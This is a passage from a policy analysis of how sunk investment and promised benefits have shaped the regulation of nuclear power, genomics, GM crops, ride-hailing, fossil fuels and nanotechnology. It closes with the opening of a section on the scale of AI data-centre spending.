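In 1985, the NRC adopted a stricter procedure for requiring changes to approved plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section, it can normally require a change only if the change would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. For newer plants, this protection begins when the NRC issues the construction permit, about when the owner starts to spend heavily.

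Suppose a new vent would prevent $30 million of expected accident damage. It would cost $10 million to include in a new design, but $50 million to fit to a running reactor, because the owner would have to shut the reactor down. The NRC could require the vent in new designs, but normally not in the running reactor.

According to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), an appeals court held that the original rule improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. Under current NRC guidelines, backfits are exempt from the cost test if they bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements or are needed for adequate protection of the public. The NRC can also redefine what level of protection is adequate.

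The backfit rule therefore constrains the regulator, but only to a limited degree. It counts only costs still to come, such as installation and lost output, which a careful regulator might weigh anyway, and not what the owner originally paid. Its main effect is that the regulator must justify a change to an existing plant before making it, which it does not have to do for a plant that nobody has yet proposed.

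In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste, but exempted plants already under construction. Utilities dropped the planned Sundesert and Stanislaus reactors, while Pacific Gas and Electric finished Diablo Canyon, which was already being built. The same legislature, with the same views on nuclear power and waste, treated planned and partly built plants differently. This is some of the best evidence that investment affects what a government is willing to do, although the exemption may also reflect the state's need for the electricity.

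The utilities argued that federal law overrode the ban. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but that states could decide whether a plant made economic sense. The Court accepted that unsolved waste disposal could make a plant unexpectedly expensive. States could therefore still refuse new reactors on economic grounds, even after thirty years of federal promotion of nuclear power.

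Federal regulators have recently moved to loosen the rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a major rewrite of its environmental rules under NEPA (Patel, 2026, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*). Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a wider set of proposals that follow a presidential order to encourage new nuclear power. As it did in the 1950s, the government is offering concessions to attract investment that companies have not yet made.

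### Germany paid to close its reactors

Germany went further than California by closing plants that were running profitably. A 2002 law limited how much electricity each reactor could produce before it had to shut. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and set firm closing dates. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

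The owners argued that they had relied on the earlier laws. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the closures but found that the owners deserved compensation for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension, and for production rights under the 2002 law that they could no longer use because of the new closure dates. It found that they were owed nothing for the extra output that the 2010 law had briefly promised. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The Swedish company Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion of this and dropped its international arbitration claim.

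Sunk capital made Germany's nuclear phase-out more expensive and kept it in the courts for years, but neither sunk capital nor the size of the industry prevented it. Cox, Johnstone and Stirling (2016), in *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power*, point out that Germany had a larger nuclear sector than Britain and had been much more successful at selling its technology abroad. Yet Germany gave up its reactors while Britain planned up to 16 gigawatts of new ones, so the strength of the industry does not explain why their policies differed.

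Cox and colleagues argue that Britain's commitment to nuclear power is hard to understand without its nuclear-powered submarines, which carry the country's nuclear weapons. The civil and military programmes share some suppliers and skilled engineers. The government called nuclear power "unattractive" in 2003 but was promising a revival by 2006, while military planners were pressing hard to preserve the ability to build submarines. Cox and colleagues present the military link as one cause among several and reject the idea of a conspiracy.

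The timing is suggestive, but gas prices and concern about climate change were also rising in those years. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Stirling said that military interests also support civil nuclear power in the United States. Yet American utilities ordered almost no reactors for three decades while the navy kept a much larger nuclear fleet. Military interests may keep a government committed to nuclear power, but they don't ensure that anyone will pay for the plants.

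## What did early investment do to the governance of genomics?

Genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, had few large fixed assets comparable to a half-built reactor. Its companies bought sequencing machines and hired scientists, but most of their market value came from patents, data and the prospect of future medicines. New rules would therefore have left few factories idle. If expectations of future benefits can constrain governments even when little has been built, the effect should be visible in genomics.

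### How much did genomics deliver?

Fortun's *Promising Genomics* follows deCODE Genetics, an Icelandic company that planned to use the genes and medical records of an entire nation. The book sets the company's science in the context of financial speculation. Hedgecoe and Martin's *The Drugs Don't Work* examines pharmacogenetics, which aims to fit drugs to patients' genes. They found people promoting two different visions of the field when little or no working technology was on sale, so much of the debate about its ethics was also speculative.

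In 1995 researchers reported that Alzheimer's patients with a gene variant called APOE4 responded less well to the drug tacrine. Most experts came to reject the result, but Hedgecoe (2006) found in *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science* that review articles kept citing it and so helped create expectations of personalised medicine.

Products came slowly, and in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, Nightingale and Martin found that a range of outputs had not kept pace with research and development spending. In a longer 2007 article with the same main title, Hopkins, Martin and colleagues found no evidence that biotechnology was revolutionising healthcare or economic development. They called the idea of a revolution a misleading basis for policy because it exaggerates the speed and extent of change.

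Genomics has produced more benefits since then. Sequencing a human genome cost tens of millions of dollars in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000, and regulators have approved several gene therapies. But officials who had planned for the promised benefits to arrive twenty years earlier were still misled.

This research is good evidence that inflated expectations reached policymakers, but it doesn't identify a rule that a government gave up because of them. The better test is what happened when governments tried to use particular policy options.

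### The fall in genomics shares in March 2000

In early 2000 the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera Genomics were competing to sequence the human genome. Since 1996 the project's main funders had required grantees to put DNA sequences in a public database within 24 hours. Celera had not released its human data, and talks about combining the two efforts had just failed.

On 14 March 2000, Clinton and Blair called for "raw fundamental data" on the genome to be freely available to scientists everywhere (*Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair*). They commended researchers who already released their data and encouraged others to do the same, but imposed no requirements. They also endorsed intellectual property protection for gene-based inventions.

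According to BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000), investors sold after erroneous reports that the Patent Office had decided genes could not be patented. The stocks lost the $10.4 billion in one day. CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000) reported that the Nasdaq biotech index fell more than 12 per cent and Celera's shares fell 25 per cent, while Lewis, in *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*, put Celera's fall at 19 per cent.

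The government started reassuring people the same day. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane and Dr. Francis Collins* (2000), Lane, the president's science adviser, repeated that the statement was not about patents. When reporters told him that genomics shares were falling, he said he saw "no reason to connect the two". Two days later the Patent and Trademark Office's *PTO Offers Training Materials for Interim Written Description and Utility Guidelines* (2000) confirmed that genes remained patentable under the same rules as before.

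Clinton returned to the subject on 5 April, admitting that "Tony Blair and I crashed the market there for a day". He said that anyone who discovered something with a specific commercial application should be able to patent it. BIO (2000), the biotechnology industry's lobby, published his remarks with its thanks. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that Celera's shares rose 56 per cent the day Clinton spoke, to $115. In June the White House (2000) reaffirmed Clinton's support for patents on genetic discoveries with "substantial and credible uses".

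The government's position had hardly changed, although the episode looks like investors disciplining a government in three weeks. Clinton and Blair had endorsed gene patents in their original statement, and the head of one genomics company told Seachrist that the statement was really good news for that reason. The Patent Office also went ahead with new guidelines on how useful a gene must be before anyone can patent it. It published an interim version in December 1999, whose basic approach BIO supported, and the final version in January 2001.

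Share prices also depended less on patent policy than the headlines suggested. Bastin and Hübner (2006), in *Concentrated Announcements on Clustered Data*, found that the political statements had a major impact on biotechnology shares, with some groups of companies responding more than others. But Celera closed at $142 on the day of the statement and at about $74 on 4 April, so it lost more after the Patent Office had corrected the mistake than on the day itself. By February 2001 the ten genomics companies tracked in BioCentury's *Ebb & Flow* (2001) had lost 64 per cent of their value since the statement, although the government had supported gene patents throughout. BioCentury attributed the decline to investors turning to companies with products.

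The episode therefore did not deprive the two governments of any option they are known to have wanted. It may have discouraged officials from proposing real limits on gene patents, since a statement with no legal force had been followed by a loss of $10.4 billion in a day, but there is no record of such a proposal.

Early government investment had a clearer effect, and an opposite one. It kept the raw data open, because a patent requires something new and each sequence that the Human Genome Project published became harder for anyone else to patent.

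### Patents on human genes

Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, found the location and sequence of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in the 1990s. An average American woman has a 12 to 13 per cent risk of breast cancer, but certain mutations in these genes raise it to between 50 and 80 per cent. Myriad's patents gave it the sole right to isolate the genes, which any laboratory has to do to test for the mutations. When the University of Pennsylvania offered its own test, Myriad sent a letter alleging infringement, and the university stopped.

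The Patent Office had granted patents on human genes since the early 1980s. Over 29 years it issued an estimated 2,645 patents claiming isolated DNA. A group of doctors, patients and professional bodies sued, arguing that Myriad had patented a product of nature. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the patents on isolated genes by a 2–1 vote.

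Judge Alan Lourie thought isolating a gene creates a new molecule, because it cuts the chemical bonds at both ends. He added that if the law was to change, "contrary to the settled expectation of the inventing and investing communities", Congress should change it. Judge William Bryson would have struck the patents down.

That left Judge Kimberly Moore with the deciding vote, and the chemistry alone did not persuade her. She accepted patents on short fragments of DNA because they have new uses, such as detecting mutations. But a whole isolated gene seemed to her to do only what it does in the body, and she might have rejected patents on whole genes if she had been deciding the question on a "blank canvas". However, the industry had invested heavily, relying on the Patent Office's practice of granting them, and she was unwilling to destroy thousands of existing property rights.

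Decision-makers seldom answer the counterfactual test as directly as Moore did. Her opinion also offers a point of comparison, since she did not believe anyone could patent an entire isolated chromosome, partly because there were no settled expectations or extensive property rights to protect. She also observed that the Patent Office could stop granting new gene patents without affecting the old ones. California drew the same distinction between planned reactors and those under construction.

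The protection lasted ten months, until the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc.* (2013) that a naturally occurring stretch of DNA is not patentable merely because someone has isolated it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Myriad had found something important but had not created anything, and that extensive effort was not enough for a patent. The Court still allowed patents on complementary DNA, or cDNA, a laboratory copy that leaves out the parts of a gene that don't code for proteins.

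Thomas dealt with Myriad's reliance interest in a footnote, writing that such concerns, "insofar as they are relevant, are better directed to Congress". The government had also undermined Myriad's position by arguing in court against the practice of its own Patent Office. Myriad received no compensation, and Congress did not restore the patents.

In Thomas's view, the Patent Office had promised something the law never allowed. That would make the ruling different from the broken patent promise in Kydland and Prescott's example, though the two may look similar and the difference may not reassure investors much.

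But Myriad had less left to lose than the size of the industry suggests. The last of the disputed patents was due to expire in December 2015, so the ruling ended the company's 17-year monopoly only about two and a half years early. The exception for cDNA also limited the damage to other companies, which can use cDNA to make cells produce a protein they would not normally make. The Court showed that it would override settled expectations, but in a case where doing so did relatively little damage.

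Within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling, several laboratories announced cheaper BRCA tests, according to the Ohio State University Comprehensive Cancer Center's *The Supreme Court Gene Patenting Decision Has Far Reaching Consequences*. Some later charged a few hundred dollars, compared with Myriad's $4,000. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that it would cut its rate from $2,795 to $1,438 for 2014. BioCentury's *Myriad down on BRCA reimbursement cut* reported that Myriad's shares fell 14 per cent when the company confirmed the new rate.

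Myriad nevertheless still held about 85 per cent of the American market for BRCA tests in 2016, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2016). It had sued its new competitors, and AJMC's *A Year After Supreme Court Ruling* (2014) reported that those cases were still running in August 2014. It also had years of private records showing which mutations were dangerous, which its rivals lacked.

The company had argued that it needed the patents to attract investors, and *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Human Genes Can't Be Patented* reports its worry that new discoveries would stop if genetic testing became unprofitable. Investors did not abandon biotechnology as a whole. The Nasdaq biotech index rose by more than half during 2013, though probably much more because of hopes for new drugs than because of genetic tests.

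American law was therefore still able to open BRCA testing to competition thirty years after the first human gene patents, although reliance on existing patents delayed the change and nearly prevented it.

### Tests that skipped federal approval

Myriad's test also had an advantage that did not depend on patents. It was a laboratory-developed test, meaning one that a single laboratory designs and runs itself instead of selling as a kit. A 1976 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices. The FDA maintained that the law covered laboratory-developed tests, but for decades it chose not to enforce most of the requirements against them.

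There was a reasonable case for this at first, because the early tests were mostly simple ones that hospital laboratories ran for their own patients. Under a separate 1988 law, federal inspectors check whether laboratories are competent, but laboratories don't have to prove to them that a test's result predicts disease.

Genomics made the arrangement much more valuable because a company could develop a complex test in one laboratory, accept samples from the whole country and never apply for FDA approval. By the 2020s the FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 such tests. The agency proposed stricter oversight in 2014 but shelved the plan after the 2016 election, and a bill to create a new system failed in Congress in 2022.

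In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would phase out its general restraint over four years. Laboratories could keep most existing tests on the market without FDA review, provided they did not change them significantly. The FDA feared that patients would otherwise lose tests they relied on.

This exemption is a form of grandfathering, and it is the best sign in this episode that an established industry affected a rule. But it also benefited patients, so protecting companies' money was not its only purpose.

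On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule. The plaintiffs were the American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents commercial laboratories, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, which had earlier defeated Myriad's patents. Jordan held that a medical device is a physical article, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, and that Congress had legislated separately for laboratories in 1988. The FDA did not appeal, and withdrew the rule in September 2025.

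The wording of the law decided the case. The law's definition of a device would have been the same without any investment in genetic testing, and a judge who read it as Jordan did would have had to reach the same result. Investment may have helped pay for the lawsuit, but hospital and university laboratories with much less money at stake also opposed the rule.

Delay may have mattered more. Until June 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice a few weeks after the FDA issued its rule. The same rule would probably have had a better chance of surviving in court if the FDA had issued it in the 1990s.

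Investment can't explain why the FDA first held back, because in 1976 there was no large industry to protect. It seems more likely that leniency attracted the investment, which then made the leniency harder to end. By the time of the 2014 proposal, commercial laboratories had a great deal to lose, although a change of president also contributed to the proposal's failure.

The FDA's treatment of 23andMe, a company that sold genetic tests directly to the public, supports the view that law mattered more than money. In November 2013 the agency ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate. 23andMe had raised more than $100 million, but it complied and resumed some reports from 2015, after the FDA had reviewed them. The FDA's legal position was stronger in this case because its restraint had never covered tests that people ordered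 for themselves.

The FDA can no longer require approval for laboratory-developed tests in general unless Congress grants it the power or another court disagrees with Jordan. A government lost more in this episode than in any of the others in genomics.

### Iceland's health database

Iceland wrote a promise into law. Many Icelanders share ancestors, which makes it easier to trace the genes behind a disease. *DeCODEing Iceland's DNA* (Science Creative Quarterly, 2003) explains that deCODE hoped to profit by linking genetic data to the medical records of the country's 275,000 inhabitants and selling what it learned to drug companies.

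In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed an act that allowed a single licensee to build a database of the nation's medical records. The licensee did not need patients' consent, but patients could opt out, and about 20,000 did. In January 2000 the government gave deCODE a twelve-year licence. Supporters expected the project to bring skilled jobs and better healthcare, while many doctors objected to handing over records without patients' permission.

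The promise-requirement cycle describes the next few years well. Many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, and the price fell sharply after the company listed in New York in 2000. Iceland had already offered the company its records, and in 2002 parliament authorised the government to guarantee up to $200 million of the company's bonds so that it could develop drugs.

Nobody used the guarantee or built the database. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled for Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, who wanted to keep her dead father's records out of the database. His records could reveal things about her because she had inherited his genes. The court found that the act did not protect privacy as well as the constitution required.

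The ruling was easy to obey because it came before anyone had merged the records. deCODE could also work with volunteers who gave written consent, and more than 100,000 Icelanders eventually took part. The company went bankrupt in 2009, but the American drug company Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million. The UCLA Institute for Society and Genetics' *Why Iceland Is the World's Greatest Genetic Laboratory* describes deCODE as having collected and analysed Icelandic genomes for 18 years.

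Iceland could still require consent, even though its parliament had given up that option, and the research survived. The promise led to a law and nearly to a state guarantee, but the arrangement did not last once a court had objected, probably because so little depended on the database by then.

### What happened to 23andMe's data

Unlike deCODE, 23andMe assembled the database it had promised its investors. Customers paid for reports on their ancestry and health, and most agreed to let researchers use their DNA. The company hoped to turn the data into drugs. GlaxoSmithKline invested $300 million in 2018, and investors valued 23andMe at about $3.5 billion when it went public in 2021.

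23andMe did not bring any drugs to market, and few people need to buy the same genetic test twice. In 2023, hackers obtained information about 6.9 million of its users. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million people.

The data was one of the few valuable things the company had left, and a bankrupt company normally has to sell its assets to pay its creditors. The privacy policy had told customers that their information might pass to a new owner. Regeneron, a drug company, bid $256 million but lost to the TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which offered $305 million.

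More than two dozen states went to court to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. In June 2025 the bankruptcy judge approved the sale to TTAM, which had agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. California and several other states still objected.

If only one customer in five had answered a request for consent, the buyer would have received three million records instead of 15 million and would presumably have paid much less, leaving less for the creditors. A law passed in 2006, when 23andMe was founded, could have required consent for any future sale at almost no cost, because the company had no database yet and its lenders would have known the rule before they lent.

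Customers could still ask 23andMe to delete their data, and about 1.9 million had done so by June 2025. Deletion stops new uses of the data, but it can't remove the data from completed research.

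## What do other technologies add to the comparison?

Nuclear utilities invested in power plants, and genomics companies in patents and data. Commitments in other fields took different forms. For example, farmers had switched to a new seed, passengers relied on an app, investors had treaty guarantees of compensation, and forecasters had predicted machines that nobody had built.

### The same seeds in America and Europe

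In 1986, before any company was selling genetically modified crops, the American government decided to regulate them under the laws that already covered food, pesticides and plant pests. It reasoned that officials should judge the product regardless of how it was made. Farmers began planting modified soybeans on a large scale in 1996, and by 2000 these covered more than half of the country's soybean land. The government has kept the same basic approach.

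The European Community passed a law specific to genetically modified organisms in 1990, which gave member governments a say in each approval. The Community approved several crops, then no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004, because a group of member states refused to accept any until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

The companies' research spending can't explain this difference, because many of the same firms wanted to sell on both continents, and some of the largest, including Novartis and AgrEvo, were European. Farmers probably mattered more. A ban in the United States would have taken away a seed that thousands of them already used, while hardly anyone in Europe grew modified crops. The foreign car makers in Mexico gained bargaining power in a similar way, once local suppliers and customers depended on them.

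But Europe also differed in other ways. In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread to humans, and many Europeans stopped trusting officials about food. The lenient American rules also came before the planting boom, so farmers' investment may have helped preserve them but can't have produced them.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals of genetically modified crops. Seed companies still gained only a small market in Europe after the ruling. In 2015 the European Union let each member state ban cultivation of these crops, and more than half of them did.

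### Growing too popular to ban

Some companies start a business before they know whether it is legal. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) examines firms whose business plans depend heavily on getting the law changed. Its main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. Most large cities limited the number of taxis, but Uber often launched without permission and argued that the old rules did not apply. It sometimes set fares so low that it lost money on each ride, which attracted passengers who would complain if a city shut the service down.

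Drivers supplied the cars, so Uber had few fixed assets in any one city, and Vernon's hostage argument hardly applied to it. Uber could not recover the money it had spent on cheap fares, but that spending had won it political support.

Uber's strategy of building public support and launching before it had permission worked in Portland, Oregon. Uber first gave away ice cream, which provided it with a list of likely supporters. In December 2014 it launched its cheaper service before the city had allowed it, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition supporting it in the first four hours. The city sued and Uber paused the service, but in April 2015 the council voted to let ride-hailing companies operate under trial rules. The city's auditor later fined Uber $2,000, the maximum, for breaking lobbying rules.

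Uber failed to keep its UberPop service running in Paris. UberPop let people without a professional licence carry passengers, and a French law of 2014 made it illegal. Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising on the radio. In June 2015 taxi drivers blocked roads and police detained two Uber managers. Uber suspended UberPop the following month, and France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in September. Uber continued to operate in Paris with licensed drivers.

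The taxi drivers had sunk costs too, since a Paris licence could cost around €200,000. Early investment constrained the regulator in both cities, but in Paris the earlier investors were better organised and the law favoured them.

Political victories over ride-hailing regulation could be reversed in a later year or by another level of government. In 2015 New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit Uber's growth after its users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city council imposed a cap in 2018, when the company was much larger. In Austin, Texas, Uber and its rival Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum against fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost in May 2016 and left the city. A year later the state legislature took over the regulation of ride-hailing from cities, and both companies returned. For this reason, Collier, Dubal and Carter examine cities, state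 legislatures and courts as separate arenas in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*.

Barry and Pollman also describe campaigns in which the side with more money did worse. Established car makers had tried for decades to weaken state laws that forced them to sell through independent dealers. Tesla won exemptions from these laws in several states, although Ford was worth more than twice as much as Tesla in early 2016. A group in Ohio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana and lost. The measure would have given its backers the sole right to grow the drug. In these campaigns, a popular product seems to have mattered more than a large budget.

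### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels have had more than a century to become entrenched. In 2000 Gregory Unruh, a scholar of business and the environment, introduced the term "carbon lock-in" for the result. As Gui and Dai summarise his work, infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investments reinforce one another in a "techno-institutional complex" that resists change. Petrol cars, for example, depend on refineries, filling stations and trained mechanics, and fuel tax revenue gives the treasury a reason to keep those cars on the road.

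Unruh thought the pressure to escape would probably have to come from outside the system. Britain's experience with coal partly supports him. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. A carbon price and pollution rules made coal more expensive, while gas and wind power offered alternatives. But gas is also a fossil fuel, so Britain found it easier to give up coal than to give up fossil fuels altogether.

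### What treaties promise investors

Many foreign investors in fossil fuels also have a legal claim to compensation. *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms* (Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, 2026) counts more than 2,600 investment agreements in force. Almost all let a foreign company take a government to a private tribunal if a new policy breaches the agreement's protections. These tribunals usually have three arbitrators and allow no appeal.

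In 2022 Kyla Tienhaara and co-authors estimated in *Science* what such claims might cost if governments stopped oil and gas projects to limit global warming. Igo's *How Treaty-protected Fossil Fuel Projects Could Delay Climate Action* describes the two scenarios. Ending all new investment would put $60 billion to $234 billion at risk. Also cancelling projects that were under development but not yet producing would raise that range to $92 billion to $340 billion. The low figures assume oil at $50 a barrel and the high ones $100.

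The $340 billion is a ceiling for oil and gas production, because governments would owe that much only if every investor sued and recovered the full value of its project. According to Iberrakene and colleagues, tribunals awarded about $113 billion across all industries between 1987 and 2023, including $40 billion from one case, which Russia has not paid. States won 54 per cent of the cases against advanced economies and 41 per cent of those against emerging and developing ones. However, the $340 billion excludes coal, pipelines and gas terminals, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How treaties protecting fossil fuel investors could jeopardise global climate efforts*.

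Much of this money is not a sunk cost. Tribunals sometimes base compensation on the profits a company expected, even if it had not yet decided to build. The British firm Rockhopper spent about €36 million exploring for oil off Italy before the government banned drilling near the coast. A tribunal awarded it more than €250 million in damages and costs (Tienhaara and Green, 2025, *Climate obstruction and capital accumulation by feigned victimization*). Under that award, stopping the project would have cost Italy about seven times what Rockhopper had spent, but a review committee annulled the award in June 2025.

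Investors can also go uncompensated when a government blocks their project. After President Biden revoked the permit for TC Energy's Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, the company claimed $15 billion. A tribunal dismissed the claim in July 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

### Do these claims deter governments?

Regulatory chill occurs when a government delays, weakens or drops a rule because it fears a claim of this kind. The government may do this before anyone has complained, after a company threatens to sue, or after watching another country lose such a case.

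*Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher, 2025) reports that France weakened a 2017 law to end oil and gas extraction after the Canadian firm Vermilion threatened a claim. It also cites a former climate minister of New Zealand, who acknowledged that concern about claims was one reason the country had not phased out production more aggressively. When tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay and Australia over rules on cigarette packets, New Zealand put off its own rules until Australia had won. Iberrakene and colleagues cite two statistical studies that found the tobacco cases slowed regulation in other countries too.

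The evidence for a general effect is weaker. *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (Berge and Berger, 2019, a draft of their 2021 article) compared 855 claims against 112 countries with those countries' environmental regulation. It found no overall chill from pending or lost cases. Countries with capable bureaucracies regulated less while claims were pending, perhaps because their officials checked new rules for legal risk. Countries with weak bureaucracies regulated more, which nobody had predicted.

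These findings are compatible with the examples. Berge and Berger's data begin with a formal claim, so they can't capture a rule that officials dropped after a private threat or never drafted. A country may also pass many minor rules while giving up the one a company most opposes. IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* draws on interviews with 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario, because governments seldom publish this kind of information. Berge and Berger add that some caution may be sensible, since a government ought to consider what a rule could cost it.

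Tobacco and oil companies have therefore probably delayed particular rules in this way, but nobody has shown that treaties reduce environmental regulation in general. Governments can also leave a treaty, as the European Union decided to do in May 2024 with the Energy Charter Treaty, the basis for 41 per cent of all fossil-fuel claims. That treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves, a long form of grandfathering, so withdrawal mainly restores the freedom to decide about new projects.

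### Promises that postponed action

The promise of a technology can delay a decision even when hardly anyone has invested in it. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides international climate policy since 1992 into five phases, each with its own kind of target and expected solutions. Nuclear power and energy efficiency came first, then carbon capture at power stations, and later "negative emissions", which would remove carbon dioxide from the air. In McLaren and Markusson's account, each promise made gradual policies look adequate, delivered little, and then became a necessary part of the plan because other emissions cuts had not happened.

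Economic models helped turn these promises into delays in cutting emissions. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $100, while removing a tonne in fifty years' time will cost $200. A model that discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year counts the cost of the later removal as about $17 today. If the model is designed to find the cheapest way to meet a target, its solution will be to emit now and remove later, although nobody has built the removal machines on the scale required.

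Waiting for a new technology makes it harder to cut emissions later. Suppose a country may emit 400 more units in total and currently emits 40 a year. If it starts now, it can cut its emissions steadily to zero over twenty years. If it waits five years, still emitting 40 a year, it has 200 units left and must make the same cut in ten years.

Some promises also led to construction. McLaren and Markusson note that companies kept building fossil-fuel power stations they described as ready for carbon capture, although they seldom added the capture equipment.

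McLaren and Markusson show, mostly with British examples, that delay followed the promises, but it is less clear that the promises caused it. Governments had other reasons to avoid expensive and unpopular emissions cuts, and might have delayed them without the promises. The two also barely discuss solar power, which became cheap much faster than most forecasters expected. They accept that scientists and modellers made the promises in good faith, and that the delaying effect may have been clear only in hindsight. But they worry that politicians exaggerate such promises to reduce the pressure for other action.

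### Nanotechnology and the missing laws

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, had large public programmes and an early safety debate. The United States began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and has since spent more than $40 billion on it. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. So people were discussing rules while the technology was still easy to change, as Collingridge would have wanted.

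Few new laws on nanomaterials followed, and regulators mostly relied on existing ones. The European Union required labels on cosmetics that contain nanomaterials from 2013 and later added requirements for nanomaterials to its chemicals law. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told manufacturers to submit a one-time report of what they knew about certain nanoscale materials.

One reason was that nanotechnology's promise was hard to regulate. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, argues that promoters attracted money by claiming that very small materials show "unique phenomena", a claim that challenged normal regulatory practice. In biotechnology, by contrast, researchers and regulators had similar scientific educations. Klaessig, who had represented an employer on a chemical-industry panel, recalls a meeting on international standards where EPA officials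 asked why the definition of a nanomaterial included the word "approximately" and left out unique phenomena. Nanomaterials are usually defined as measuring roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A legal definition has to either include or exclude a particle of 105 nanometres, but size alone does not make a particle dangerous.

Heavy investment and light regulation can occur together without one causing the other, as nanotechnology suggests. It had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and its products were so varied that a single law might have made little sense. There is little sign that any government gave up a strict law it wanted in order to protect the investment.

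### The cases side by side

| Technology | Form of commitment | Who bore the losses | Did regulation follow? | What overcame the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops, United States | Company research, then farmers' reliance on the seed | Few losses from regulation | Existing product laws, kept since 1986 | Nothing so far |
| Modified crops, Europe | Company research, with little planting | Seed companies and foreign exporters | Yes, including a halt from 1998 to 2004 | Food scares, consumers and national governments |
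| Ride-hailing | Cheap fares and loyal users | Uber's investors and owners of taxi licences | Differed by city and changed over time | In Paris, national law, police and organised taxi drivers |
| Fossil fuels | Infrastructure, skills and treaty rights | Shareholders, or taxpayers where claims succeed | In part | For British coal, a carbon price, pollution rules and alternatives |
| Carbon removal | Forecasts, with little equipment | People exposed to later warming | Targets changed, but cuts lagged | Little so far |
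| Nanotechnology | Public research money | Few visible losses | A few labelling and reporting rules | No clear contest |
| Nuclear power, United States | Finished and half-built plants | Investors, customers and taxpayers | Yes, much stricter from the 1970s | Courts, accidents and a new environmental law |
| Genomics, United States | Patents, data and expectations | Mostly shareholders | Gene patents fell, but federal approval of laboratory tests did not take hold | The Supreme Court, for patents |

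The table's rows are not a reliable guide to how often investment constrains governance, because most of these well-known cases became known through disputes. Berge and Berger warn that the standard examples of regulatory chill may be outliers that researchers chose because a government had visibly backed down.

The selection can also work in the other direction. Suppose investors blocked strict rules in 60 of 100 industries, usually so quietly that historians wrote about only 10 of them. Regulators won in the other 40, and historians wrote about 30 of those. Anyone who relied on the published cases would conclude that regulators win three times out of four, when they win two times out of five.

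## How large are the commitments to AI, and how hard are they to reverse?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose models. They rent most of their computing power from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. Four hyperscalers alone expect to invest about seventy times as much in 2026 as American utilities spent on the 100 reactors they cancelled, or roughly twenty times as much after adjusting for inflation. But much of that money goes to equipment that will be out of date within a few years, so the commitment is easier to reverse than its size suggests.

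### Money spent, contracted and announced

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet spent more than $515 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the total of their full-year forecasts at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent about $250 billion in 2024. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter.

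Contracts commit companies to spending further into the future. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of purchases and had another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Together these equal more than five years of capital spending at its current rate.

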